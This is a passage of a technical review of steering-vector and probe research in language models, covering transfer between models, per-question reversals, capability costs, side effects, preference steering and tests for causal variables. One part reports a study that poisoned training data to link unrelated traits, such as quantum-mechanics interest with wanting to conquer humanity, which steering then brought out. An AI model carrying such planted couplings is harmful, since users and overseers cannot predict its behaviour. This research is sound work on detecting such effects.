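If the map is a pure rotation, the rule for moving probes and the rule for moving steering vectors give the same result. Otherwise the results can differ a lot. When Sadeghi and Becker moved probes into Gemma using the rule for steering vectors, the probes kept at most 17% of their performance.

They fitted the maps on 12,800 neutral texts and used them to move directions for truthfulness and sentiment between the same Llama, Qwen and Gemma models as before, for 12 transfers in total. Probes kept 81–91% of the target model's own above-chance performance. Mean-difference vectors kept 44–93% of their steering effect, which was less than the probes kept in 11 of the 12 transfers. The lower values were mostly for truthfulness. A direction for "unknown" showed the same pattern, with probes keeping 89–96% and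 steering vectors 30–79%.

Sadeghi and Becker give several reasons to be cautious about concluding that models are more alike in how a concept can be read than in how it can be changed. The two percentages measure different things, and AUROC has a ceiling, so a probe near the top of the scale can lose a third of the separation between the classes and still keep about 85% of its AUROC above chance. Probes kept 65–79% of their separation, and by this measure they beat steering in 9 transfers instead of 11.

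The maps also explained only 13–47% of the variance on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment, compared with 48–70% on neutral text, so errors in the maps may account for some of the lost steering effect. The 12 transfers involve only three models, and a peculiarity of one model affects eight of the transfers. Nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker set in advance.

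Their last caveat is that a transferred vector can steer a model without resembling the model's own vector. Sentiment vectors moved into Gemma from Llama and Qwen had 72% and 70% of the effect of Gemma's own vector, but their cosines with it were −0.17 and −0.02, no better than those of vectors from shuffled labels.

### One shared variable or several routes

Transfer is most useful as evidence against explanations tied to one format. The vector that Zhu and colleagues fitted to Gemma's gambles may have made the letter "A" or the word "slightly" more likely, but it is not obvious how such a vector could make a generated image happier or an old chair cleaner. If a direction works on both words and pictures, it probably affects something they have in common.

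The low cosines are harder to interpret. Let *s* be a direction of length one, and suppose that the text vector and the image vector are

*v*₁ = ½*s* + *r*₁

*v*₂ = ½*s* + *r*₂

where the remainders *r*₁ and *r*₂ are at right angles to *s* and to each other. If both vectors have length one, their cosine is ¼, close to what Xing and colleagues measured. If behaviour responds only to *s*, the two vectors have exactly the same effect. In that case a low cosine is no objection to a shared variable. It does mean that neither vector is that variable, because three-quarters of the squared length of each is something else, which could cause side effects.

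Gemma's sentiment vector looks like an extreme case of this. As a probe, it barely separates positive from negative reviews (AUROC 0.63), so most of its length is probably unrelated to sentiment. When Sadeghi and Becker corrected the Llama and Qwen directions for variation within the classes, the cosines rose to as much as 0.50 for Llama and 0.64 for Qwen.

But two vectors can have equal effects without acting on a shared variable. Suppose the text vector is (1, 0), the image vector is (0, 1), and the answer depends on the sum of the two coordinates. The vectors are orthogonal, but adding either one changes the answer by the same amount, each through a different coordinate. Separate mechanisms like these would produce equal effects with a low cosine.

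A result from Xing and colleagues seems to favour a shared variable. They averaged the emotion vectors from all their models and stimuli, then split each of Qwen3-VL's vectors into a part inside the space spanned by those averages and a part outside it. The part inside steered the model slightly better than the whole vector did, and the part outside had very little effect.

Separate routes can give the same result, though. Suppose the text vector is (1, 0), the image vector is (0, 1), and a vector's effect is the sum of its coordinates. The average of the two vectors is (0.5, 0.5). The text vector splits into a part along this average, (0.5, 0.5), and a remainder, (0.5, −0.5). The part along the average has the full effect of 1 and the remainder has none, even though the example contains no shared variable.

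Removing the text vectors would be more informative than adding them. If emotions in text and faces depend on a shared variable, removing these vectors from the activations while the model processes a face should make the model worse at recognising emotions. If the model handles text and faces separately, removing the text vectors should impair recognition no more than removing random ones.

The vectors in these experiments also come from labelled stories, pictures and sentences, not from a model's choices. To test preferences directly, researchers could fit a direction to a model's choices between written gambles, then add it to the image tokens of gambles drawn as pie charts. They could use Gemma-3-27B, which reads images as well as text. Gilg and colleagues have already steered its task choices, and Xing and colleagues have steered how it interprets faces.

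## Checking reliability and side effects

Most of the steering effects so far are averages over many questions. Before describing steering as control, a researcher also needs to know how the model's answer to each question changed and how many answers moved the wrong way. The researcher also needs to check whether the model can still do other tasks and write readable text, and whether any other behaviour changed.

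### Questions that move the wrong way

Let *m* be the logit of the answer that shows the target behaviour minus the logit of the alternative. The effect of steering on a single question is

Δ*m* = *m* with steering − *m* without steering

A negative Δ*m* means steering made the target behaviour less likely. The table shows an invented example in which a researcher tests two vectors for risk-taking on five choices between a gamble and a sure amount.

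| Choice | Δ*m* for vector A | Δ*m* for vector B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.8 | +3.0 |
| 2 | +1.0 | +2.4 |
| 3 | +1.2 | +1.0 |
| 4 | +0.9 | −0.6 |
| 5 | +1.1 | −0.8 |
| Average | +1.0 | +1.0 |

Vector B makes the model less likely to gamble in two of the five choices. If those two involve losses, B may represent a liking for big prizes rather than for risk. A comparison with random vectors, which the risk study by Zhu and colleagues lacked, would not reveal this difference between A and B, because both outperform random vectors by the same margin. Hong attributed the inverted results in Llama to similar reversals on harmful activities.

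Steering often makes the target behaviour less likely on individual questions. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 2 7B on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's personality, attitudes and potentially dangerous behaviour. They built each mean-difference vector from 250 pairs of answers and tested it on 500 other questions. The vectors increased the target behaviour on average for all seven ways of writing the prompts, but they reduced it on about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours, and 50% is about what a vector unrelated to the behaviour would produce.

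If the effects follow a bell curve, then

share reversed = Φ(−average effect / standard deviation)

A share of one third therefore implies that the standard deviation between questions is about 2.3 times the average effect that researchers normally report.

### What predicts reliability

Each pair of answers gives an activation difference, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun's thesis on the same 36 behaviours, reports that steering had larger effects and fewer reversals when the individual differences pointed in similar directions. For the six behaviours easiest to steer, the average effect was between 2.12 and 3.15, depending on the prompt type, and the effect reversed on 9.5% to 22.5% of questions. For the six hardest, it reversed on about half the questions, and the average effect was negative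 with some prompt types.

Some of the link between agreement and effect size may come from the length of the vectors. Suppose all the differences have length one, and the average cosine between two of them is *c*. With many pairs, the steering vector's length and its average cosine with the individual differences both equal √*c*. Both fall from 0.9 to 0.5 as *c* falls from 0.81 to 0.25. Braun added the vectors without rescaling them, so behaviours with low agreement tended to get shorter vectors. This can't explain the reversals, because shortening a small vector doesn't change the sign of its effect.

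Low agreement among the activation differences is a useful warning, but raising it does not necessarily improve steering. When Braun added instructions or worked examples to the prompts, the differences agreed much more closely. With some of these prompts, the vector from ten pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from the full data for most behaviours. Yet no prompt type was consistently better at steering, and with each type, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on between 29% and 43% of questions. The extra agreement probably came from the instruction, which affects every pair in much the same way.

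Steering vectors built from different prompts for the same behaviour had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. The different prompts tended to produce effective vectors for the same behaviours, with correlations often above 0.8. However, the vectors did not tend to work on the same questions, and some of those correlations were negative. Two vectors can therefore have similar average effects but steer the model the wrong way on different questions.

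The other predictor was how well the steering direction separated the two classes of activations, measured by the gap between their averages divided by their typical spread. A direction fitted to separate the classes is less informative. Fisher's discriminant, for example, separated the activations fully even for behaviours that were hard to steer. But Braun fitted and tested it on the same 1,000 activations, each with 4,096 coordinates, so it was almost certain to separate them.

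These results come from one older model and multiple-choice questions, but checking agreement takes little extra compute because it needs only the activations already used to build the vector. A direction fitted to utility scores has no pairs to compare, so a researcher can instead refit it on different subsets of the options, as Gilg and colleagues did.

### The cost in ability

Strong steering can change the target behaviour but also make the model worse at other tasks. If a researcher chooses the steering strength after seeing the test results, the reported trade-off will look better than it is. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) avoided this by fixing every setting before the final test.

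The study covered four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), refusal and a preference for immediate rewards. Raj built mean-difference vectors from one set of questions and used a second set to choose the layer where steering had the largest effect. At that layer, Raj chose the strength that changed the behaviour most while keeping the loss of accuracy within a limit on each of three multiple-choice benchmarks, which covered academic knowledge, science and common sense. The limit was 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, and the lower end of the confidence interval had to stay within it. Raj applied the limit only when choosing the strength, so a different layer might have offered a better trade-off between steering and accuracy.

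Seven behaviours, two directions of steering and four models make 56 combinations. The table shows how many had a usable strength above zero, and how many of those both changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit on new questions.

| Permitted loss | Usable strength found | Passed both final tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 |

The change in behaviour carried over to new questions. Across all the chosen settings, steering moved the probability of the target answer by 12.5 points on the questions used for selection and 12.4 points on new ones. Under the 1-point limit, 23 of the 24 settings still changed the behaviour, so nearly all the failures came from the ability tests.

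Some of those failures may be due to statistical uncertainty. If steering changes 5% of the answers on a 1,500-question benchmark, half for the better and half for the worse, accuracy stays the same but the margin of error is about one point, so a harmless setting could easily fail. The behaviour test is easier to pass because it requires only a clearly positive average effect. A setting could pass it even if a third of its questions moved the wrong way.

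Raj also compared the vectors with random ones that changed the model's output on unrelated prompts by the same amount, an approach similar to Sadeghi and Becker's fixed side-effect budget. The random vectors had almost no average effect on the target behaviours, so general disruption doesn't explain the results.

The three benchmarks did not detect other losses. With the settings chosen under the 3-point limit, accuracy on GSM8K, school maths problems that require written working, fell by an average of 10.2 points. Each test had only 64 problems, and only 14 of the 56 drops could individually be distinguished from chance. Perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token, also rose by 6.6% on average, and by more under stronger pushes. A multiple-choice benchmark may not detect such damage because the model only has to rank a few options, whereas an early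 mistake in a written solution can make the rest wrong.

### When steering one behaviour brings out another

In Raj's tests, the cosine between two steering vectors only weakly predicted how steering one behaviour would change another. The tests covered all 42 ordered pairs of the seven behaviours, at seven depths in each model, with pushes of 20% of the usual activation length. The rank correlation between the cosine and the change in the other behaviour was 0.29. It fell to 0.04 when Raj ignored the signs and compared only the sizes, so a cosine near zero did not mean that the side effect would be small. Side effects were largest about 42% of the way through the models, which is also around where three of the four models were easiest to steer.

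Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, deliberately created side effects. They mixed 1,000 documents about an invented character with two unrelated traits into ordinary web text, and trained Qwen3.5-9B on the result. One such character, Ducky, explains science in the style of a rubber duck and discourages people from having friends. After training, the model did not noticeably show either trait. Hahm and colleagues then built a steering vector for one trait and checked whether it also produced the other.

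They also repeated the test after removing the overlap between the two traits' vectors, the same way Sofroniew and colleagues removed neutral directions from Claude's emotion vectors.

The table gives the highest rate at which the second trait appeared, over all the layers and strengths they tried.

| Steered trait | Trait that also appeared | Original vector | Overlap removed |
|---|---|---|---|
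| Loving owls | Loving acacia trees | 60% | 70% |
| Interest in quantum mechanics | Wanting to conquer humanity | 90% | 80% |
| Explaining science like a rubber duck | Discouraging friendships | 70% | 60% |

Removing the overlap hardly changed these maximum rates. The differences of ten points are too small to interpret, since the researchers apparently used ten questions per trait, so each difference would be a single answer. The second trait appeared only at some layers and strengths, so the table's maximum rates don't show steering's typical effect. The same kind of steering never brought out the second trait in a model without the special training.

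An invented example shows how the side effect can remain after the correction. Suppose that activations have one coordinate for each of the two traits and a third for the character, and that the trait vectors, before scaling, are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Removing the first vector's overlap with the second leaves (1, −½, ½), which still contains half of the original push towards the character. If later layers respond strongly enough to that coordinate, the second trait can still appear.

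The side effect also occurs without steering. Instructing the trained model to show the first trait brought out the second in 45% to 56% of answers. The model evidently learned the link between the traits, so a cleaner vector may not prevent the side effect. Hahm and colleagues wrote the training documents to create this link, so it isn't known how often ordinary training creates such links. For a vector meant to increase risk-taking, it is sensible to measure other traits that the model might associate with gamblers, even if the vectors for those traits are at right angles to it.

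### Sharing money and searching for a job

The same technique can work in one economic task and fail in another. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) tested open-weight models on two such tasks in *What Do LLMs Want?*, a US Federal Reserve working paper. In the dictator game, the model decides what share of a pot of money to offer another player, who can't punish a low offer. A player who cares only about money offers nothing. Most of the models offered about half.

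To turn the offers into preferences, the researchers assumed that the model values an offer at

(1 − *p*) − α · max(1 − 2*p*, 0) − β · max(2*p* − 1, 0)

The first term is the share the model keeps. α sets the penalty for getting more than the other player, and β the penalty for getting less. When the model gives away less than half the pot, giving away another tenth lowers the first term by 0.1 and the inequality penalty by 0.2α, so an even split is best whenever α exceeds 0.5. Converted from the logarithms in the paper, the estimates of α are about 1.5 for Phi 4, 2.3 for Mistral Small 3.2 and 3.7 for OLMo 2, compared with 0.42 for people. Llama 4 Maverick, at 0.17, was one of the few selfish models.

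The exact values are less reliable than whether they fall above or below 0.5. The fitted model also includes a noise level λ. The pattern of offers below half depends only on (2α − 1)/λ, and the pattern above half only on (1 + 2β)/λ. These two quantities aren't enough to determine α, β and λ separately, so a larger α with more noise fits the same offers equally well. The generous models appear more averse to inequality than people are, but the size of the difference can't be determined from the data.

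Cook and colleagues built steering vectors from prompts that called the model either "rationally optimizing" or "fair and equitable" in a version of the game disguised as currency trading. The vectors also worked in the ordinary game, moving offers towards zero in one direction and towards half in the other. Gemma 3, which offered nothing without steering, moved towards equal offers only when the steering was extremely strong.

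In the second task, the model is an unemployed worker who receives a daily benefit and a new job offer each day. Accepting an offer fixes the wage for life. A patient worker waits for a better wage, so the lowest wage a model accepts implies a discount factor, the value today of a dollar received tomorrow. The average discount factors were mostly between 0.2 and 0.8, which is extremely impatient for a delay of one day.

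Steering was much less dependable here. Cook and colleagues tried vectors for patience and risk tolerance, and neither worked consistently. The risk vector moved Phi 4's discount factor over a wide range, up to about 0.85, but had no effect on Gemma 3 at any strength. They suggest that models may represent some preferences too diffusely for one vector to capture.

Unstable measurement could be part of the problem too. Even for one model and one version of the prompt, the discount factor typically had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3 across different wages, benefits and risks. Describing the task as a job search instead of the sale of a financial asset raised the discount factor by 0.46 in Mistral Small 3.1 and lowered it by 0.38 in Phi 4. If these numbers don't measure one stable preference, there is no single preference for a patience vector to change. Gemma 3's resistance to steering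 is probably specific to this task or these vectors, since Gilg and colleagues steered the same model's task choices almost completely.

In *Computational Basis of Large Language Models' Decision Making in Social Simulation*, Ma (2026) uses the dictator game with a different kind of target, namely how much the model's decision depends on attributes such as its character's gender. Ma extracts a vector for the change from "male" to "female", removes its overlap with the vectors for other variables, and adds the result back while the model decides. Ma reports that this can substantially alter how a variable relates to the decision. The average offer is a poor measure of success because it could stay the same even if the gap between male and female characters disappeared. The couplings found by Hahm and colleagues are also a reason to check the other variables directly, even after removing the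 overlap.

### Preferences near their limit

Some preferences leave little room for steering to strengthen them. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models*, studied pairs such as "men and women", which are grammatical in either order but usually appear in one. They fitted a Lasso probe to Qwen3-4B's activations to predict how strongly people prefer one order in large text corpora. Adding the probe's direction changed the model's probabilities for the two orders.

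Yang and colleagues calculate the probability of the order A–B from the log-probabilities *s* that the model assigns to the two phrases:

*P*(A–B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*AB − *s*BA))

If steering raises the log-odds of a choice by 1, a probability of 50% becomes 73%, but a probability of 97% becomes only 99%. This ceiling can make a working vector look weak when the model already has a strong preference on many of the test items. It can also make random disturbance look like a reversal, because an item at 97% has far more room to fall than to rise. Reporting the change in log-odds alongside the change in probability makes both problems easier to spot.

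### From choosing to writing

A vector that changes which answer a model picks may not change what it writes. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) reports that steering for traits such as altruism and forgiveness shifted both the models' moves in economic games and the reasons they gave, but that the moves and reasons could diverge. Harada and Hamada (2026) similarly report that control over a model's internal representation of personality concepts did not fully carry over to its generated behaviour.

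Raj measured the gap by giving the models 24 open-ended prompts for each of three behaviours, using settings that had met the 3-point limit. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 4 for how much of the behaviour they showed, without being told which had been steered.

| Behaviour | Steered down | No steering | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
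| Hallucination (making things up) | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy changed as intended in both directions. Steering against hallucination seems to have made it slightly worse, so an operator who relied on the multiple-choice result would have applied the vector without reducing hallucination. The scores also leave out the worst failures. Before scoring, Raj excluded 12 of the 288 sets of answers because at least one answer in each was unfinished at 4,096 tokens. All 12 came from Llama 3.1, seven of them when Raj steered it to refuse less.

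## Judging whether the direction is a causal variable

A vector can change a model's choices on most questions, with few side effects, without being the variable that the model itself uses to choose. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort claims about the inside of a model by the evidence that each one needs, using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's account of causal questions. Applied to preferences, this separates three claims:

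- The activations predict the choice. A probe that works on new options is enough to show this, but the model may not use what the probe reads.
- Changing the activations changes the choice. This takes an experiment, with random vectors for comparison, and the result holds only for the prompts and strengths tested.
- The direction is a causal variable. It carries the influence of the options on the choice, and it does so in the same way across contexts.

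Joshi and colleagues argue that steering with a vector shows only that the vector can change the model's choice. The vector may mix several concepts, it may be one of many that work, or it may work through a shortcut that the model doesn't normally take. Before calling the direction a causal variable, they want evidence that it transfers to new settings, affects only a limited part of the model's behaviour, and combines with other computations as a stated theory predicts.

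Pearl's scheme also has a level for counterfactuals, such as what the model would have chosen in a particular case if one activation had been different. Joshi and colleagues consider such claims very hard to establish. The difficulty seems smaller for a neural network than for a patient, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with everything else fixed. It is harder to know whether a given change to the activations lowers the model's preference for the option without changing anything else.

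Papers often fail to distinguish these levels. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues had a language model compare the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. About 54% of the claims could be read as stronger than the method allowed, or 47% after discounting conventional phrases such as "the circuit". The study did not test whether the findings were wrong.

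### Three rival explanations

If a direction both predicts and steers a model's choices, a shared cause could explain this. The topic of a task could affect both the probe's score and the choice, and steering with the vector could work because it contains some of the model's representation of the topic. The reversal under Gemma's evil persona is evidence against this explanation, because the tasks, and therefore their topics, stayed the same.

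The vector may instead act on the answer tokens, as the one that Zhu and colleagues fitted may do, without affecting how the model values anything. Swapping the options and changing their labels can test for this. If vectors acted only on answer tokens, it would be hard to explain why they transfer from text to images.

The remaining alternative explanation is that the intervention produces activations that ordinary text never produces, and so changes the output through a route the model doesn't normally use.

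### How an intervention can open a new route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies a number. It turns the input *x* into three hidden numbers and computes its output *y* from them:

*h* = (*x*, 0, *x*)

*y* = 0 · *h*₁ + 2 · *h*₂ + 1 · *h*₃

The output equals the input, and the information travels through *h*₃. The number *h*₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so Makelov and colleagues call it disconnected. They call *h*₂ dormant because it would have a large effect on the output but is always zero.

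The direction *v* = (1, 1, 0)/√2 leaves out *h*₃. The network's position along *v* is *x*/√2, so it predicts the output perfectly. The direction also appears to control the output. Suppose the input is 1, and a researcher replaces the network's position along *v* with the position from a run where the input was 5. The hidden numbers change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 · 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5.

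Adding a multiple of *v* raises the output too, and removing the component along *v* brings the output to zero for any input. This direction would therefore pass prediction, steering and removal tests, even though *h*₃ alone determines the output when nobody intervenes. The part of *v* that varies with the input is different from the part that affects the output.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. The model had to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, with the recipient's name as the right answer. The researchers searched for directions that make the model answer as though the two names had appeared in the opposite order. The table shows how much each replacement reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

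| What the researchers replaced | Inside an MLP layer | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Position along the direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same, without the disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

An MLP layer is the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately. In the MLP layer, most of the direction's effect depended on a component that cannot influence the output by itself, and replacing the whole activation didn't help at all. Makelov and colleagues found an even more effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, so finding an effective direction is little evidence of what the layer had learned.

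Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. They note that the MLP direction changed the model's actual answer in at most 4.2% of cases, and they read this as a failure to find anything. They also apply the test for a disconnected part to *h*₃ in the copying network. Removing the part of (0, 0, 1) that can't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Replacing the position along that vector moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, so the test rejects the direction that everyone agrees is genuine.

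That figure depends on leaving the shortened vector at its reduced length. If the vector is scaled back to length one, it moves the output to 5, but so does the corresponding part of *v*. Without rescaling, the genuine direction keeps 20% of its effect and *v* keeps 40%. Neither version of the test singles out *v*, so Wu and colleagues are right that it is unreliable in this network. Makelov and colleagues show that rotating the network's hidden numbers lets *v* and *h*₃ swap roles, so the network may be too simple to settle the dispute, but the results with random weights are harder to dismiss.

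Preference directions come from the residual stream, where this problem is less likely because no signal from earlier layers can bypass the intervention at that token. But steering can still push an activation far outside its usual range. If liked and disliked options differ by 2 units along a direction and steering only works with a push of 40, then successful steering is weak evidence about how the model ordinarily chooses. Researchers can check for this by expressing the push as a multiple of the natural difference between options.

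### Counting the vectors with the same effect

Even without unusual activations, many vectors can have the same effect. Let *m* again be the margin between the logits of the two answers, and let *g* be its gradient, which gives the rate at which *m* changes with each coordinate of the activation. For a small push,

change in *m* ≈ *c* · (*g·v*)

Any vector *v′* with *g·v′* = *g·v* has the same effect as *v*. In a space of *d* dimensions, this condition leaves *v′* free to vary in *d* − 1 of them. Each further prompt has its own gradient, which adds at most one condition, so *n* prompts leave at least *d* − *n* dimensions free. Gilg and colleagues tested their direction on 150 pairs of tasks in a model with *d* = 5,376, which leaves at least 5,226. If a researcher reports only the average effect, there is a single condition, and *d* − 1 dimensions remain free.

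The alternatives need not resemble the original. Suppose there are three coordinates and two prompts, with gradients (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1). The vector (1, 0, 0) changes both margins by 2, and so does the perpendicular vector (0, 2, 2). The second vector is almost three times as long, so comparing them at equal length would distinguish them. Strong pushes, for which the linear formula fails, might also distinguish them.

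Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make a much stronger claim. They argue that infinitely many vectors have the same effect on the model's whole output, not just on one margin. Their proof uses the Jacobian *J*, a matrix that contains the gradient of every token's logit:

logits after steering ≈ logits before + *c* · *Jv*

If *u* is in the null space of *J*, meaning *Ju* = 0, then *J*(*v* + *u*) = *Jv*, so adding *u* to the steering vector *v* has no effect.

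The algebra is correct, but it requires the matrix *J* to have a null space. *J* has a row for every token in the vocabulary and a column for every coordinate of the activation, so it has far more rows than columns, and its shape doesn't guarantee a null space. The paper's definition of equivalence also covers all prompts, and *J* differs from prompt to prompt, so the same *u* must lie in the null space of *J* for every prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath assume that it does. Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction in GPT-2 Small's residual stream with no effect on any later component, and found none.

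To estimate the size of the null space, Venkatesh and Kurapath recorded activations on 200 prompts and counted the dimensions along which the activations varied noticeably. They found 57 to 63 out of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B and 116 to 139 out of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B, and treated the rest as having no effect on the output. But 200 activations can vary around their average in at most 199 dimensions, so this method would have given a low count for any model of this size.

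It also measures the wrong thing. The dormant number *h*₂ in the copying network never varies, yet the output is more sensitive to it than to any other hidden number. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge they have not verified that the two spaces coincide.

### Traits that match and outputs that don't

In their main experiment, they built mean-difference vectors for five traits, such as formality and politeness. They added random vectors at right angles to these and used classifiers to score the resulting text for the trait. The average difference was 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, below the 0.2 that they treat as negligible. The added vectors had length one, and the formula for the trait vectors includes no rescaling, so the additions may have been small compared with the trait vectors.

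Other results from the same paper fit the claim less well. With 50 random directions per trait, the average difference exceeded 0.2 in three of the ten combinations of model and trait. In a test across different kinds of prompt, it reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to high variance in the classifier scores, but they divide the difference by the standard deviation, so higher variance should make it smaller.

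Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared each mean-difference vector with the direction of greatest variation in the activations. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.54 but similar effects, with a difference of 0.19. They take this as striking evidence that very different vectors are equivalent, but it could equally mean that neither vector changed the sentiment score much. The sign of the cosine is also arbitrary, because the calculation could just as well have returned the direction of greatest variation pointing the opposite way.

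The most informative test compared the logits directly, using added vectors with the same norm as the steering vector. The table shows how far each change moved the next-token logits.

| Model | Trait | Steering | Adding an orthogonal vector to the steering vector | Replacing the steering vector with a random one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Formality | 43.7 | 40.9 | 57.8 |
| Qwen | Sentiment | 67.6 | 62.8 | 86.2 |
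| Qwen | Truthfulness | 113.1 | 118.2 | 165.9 |
| Qwen | Politeness | 53.1 | 53.0 | 73.1 |
| Qwen | Agreeableness | 75.7 | 64.6 | 96.9 |
| Llama | Formality | 119.1 | 64.4 | 136.6 |
| Llama | Sentiment | 87.7 | 61.8 | 100.9 |
| Llama | Truthfulness | 206.0 | 121.3 | 226.7 |
| Llama | Politeness | 116.9 | 98.7 | 144.3 |
| Llama | Agreeableness | 120.0 | 85.0 | 128.0 |

A vector in the null space would not have changed the logits. The added vectors changed them by 54% to 105% as much as steering did, so they weren't in the null space.

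Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that adding an orthogonal vector moved the logits less than replacing the steering vector with a random one. Simple geometry predicts this, because replacement removes the steering vector's effect as well as adding the random vector's. If the two effects are at right angles, the total distance is the square root of the sum of their squares. For formality in Llama, that gives √(119.1² + 64.4²) = 135, and the reported distance is 136.6. The same calculation, which doesn't assume that any direction is inert, comes within 15% of the reported distance in all ten rows.

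Trait scores and choices are coarse measurements. Many different vectors can produce the same shift in them, so the shift doesn't identify the vector. The experiments don't show that these vectors are interchangeable, and comparing full outputs would distinguish many of them.

The low number of varying dimensions could even help identify the causal variable. A causal variable has to vary with the input, so we can set aside candidates outside the space where activations vary. If that space had about 60 dimensions, a few dozen sufficiently different prompts could in principle leave only one candidate. With more than 200 prompts, the number of dimensions would probably be higher.

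### Removing the direction

The simplest way to test whether the model needs a direction is to remove the activations' component along that direction while the model runs. If choices then stop following the utility scores, and removing random directions disrupts this pattern less, the model's ordinary choices depend on something in that component. If almost nothing changes, as with Gemma's task choices, the model may not use the direction, or it may hold the same information elsewhere.

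Counting changed choices can miss a direction's effect. Suppose the model adds two copies of a task's value to get a margin of 4, and the direction carries one of them. Removing the direction halves the margin to 2, which lowers the probability of the usual choice from 98% to 88%. The usual choice stays the same, so the count misses the effect, but recording the change in margin would reveal it.

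A further step is to remove every direction that predicts the preference. If choices still follow the utility scores, the case that any of those directions is the causal variable is weak. If choices stop following the scores after this removal, but not after removing a single direction or a random subspace of the same dimension, the model probably spreads the value over several directions.

### Swapping values between inputs

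Steering is a lenient test because the researcher is free to choose the strength. An interchange intervention has less freedom. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed the method in 2020, and Wu and colleagues give the version for a direction. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, then replaces the first input's position along *v* with the second's:

*h*₁′ = *h*₁ + (*v·h*₂ − *v·h*₁) *v*

A theory of what *v* represents then has to predict the new output. The share of correct predictions is the interchange accuracy.

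For preferences, the researcher can use the utility scores to predict the effect of an intervention. Suppose tasks A, B and C have scores of 1, 0 and −1, and the model normally chooses A over B 84% of the time. The researcher changes A's position along *v* to match C's and leaves the rest of A's activation unchanged. If *v* carries the whole preference, the model should choose A over B 16% of the time, as often as it would choose C over B. If *v* carries only a quarter of the difference between A and C, A's effective score falls to 0.5 and the model should still choose A over B 69% of the time.

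Passing this test across many pairs would show that the natural differences along *v*, not just large artificial ones, are big enough to explain the choices. A partial shift would suggest that other directions account for the rest. No shift would mean either that the probe detects something the choice doesn't depend on or that the swap came too late in the network. Gilg and colleagues have copied whole activations between runs of Gemma, and a natural next experiment would be to swap only the position along their direction.

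A pass isn't conclusive, because the misleading direction in the copying network also passes. Researchers should also check whether the part of *v* that affects the choice is the part that varies between options.

### Limits of the swapping test

Swapping also gives only weak evidence if the researcher has too much freedom in choosing where in the activations to swap. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the map from activations to variables can be arbitrarily complex, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for its task. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the network solves the task and that its activations preserve all information about the input.

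In practice, Sutter and colleagues didn't even need a network that solves the task. They trained flexible non-linear maps on Pythia language models with random weights to find a variable for the order of the names in GPT-2's sentence task, and interchange accuracy reached 100%. With linear maps, by contrast, accuracy in the 410-million-parameter model rose as the model learned the task, although it was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy. The non-linear maps had low interchange accuracy on names that had not appeared in training.

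A single direction is about as simple as a map can be, so the theorem does not directly undermine preference probes. A direction fitted to utility scores also has the advantage that nobody has trained it to make swaps succeed. Searching over many layers and tokens for the best swap would weaken that advantage. The failure on new names is a good reason to test swaps on topics and formats that were not used in the fit.

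Even simple maps can allow more than one explanation of the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to check every candidate. They tested two algorithms, and both matched the network with perfect interchange accuracy, each in more than one place.

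XOR has only four possible inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. Graded utility scores for hundreds of tasks would be a much harder test, but a language model also has far more places to search for an explanation that fits. The test can rule out explanations that fail it, but a perfect score doesn't show that only one explanation is left.

### The same effect across contexts and measures

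Testing *v* in new contexts narrows the candidates further. If *v* is a variable for how much the model likes an option, a given push along *v* should change the log-odds of choosing that option by a similar amount whether the model answers with a letter, a number or a sentence. Directions fitted to different measures of the same preference should also be interchangeable. Zhu and colleagues fitted vectors to choices and to stated prices, but these pointed in quite different directions at most of the reported layers, so they have not met that standard.

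Testing another context helps only if its gradient differs from those already tested. A thousand gambles over the same three prizes, all in the same format, may rule out fewer alternatives than ten choices that differ in content, wording and type of answer. Consistent effects across varied contexts would make a shared variable more likely. Inconsistent effects could mean that the vector mixes several things, or that the model has no general preference and uses a separate variable in each setting.

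### Buying a unique answer with assumptions

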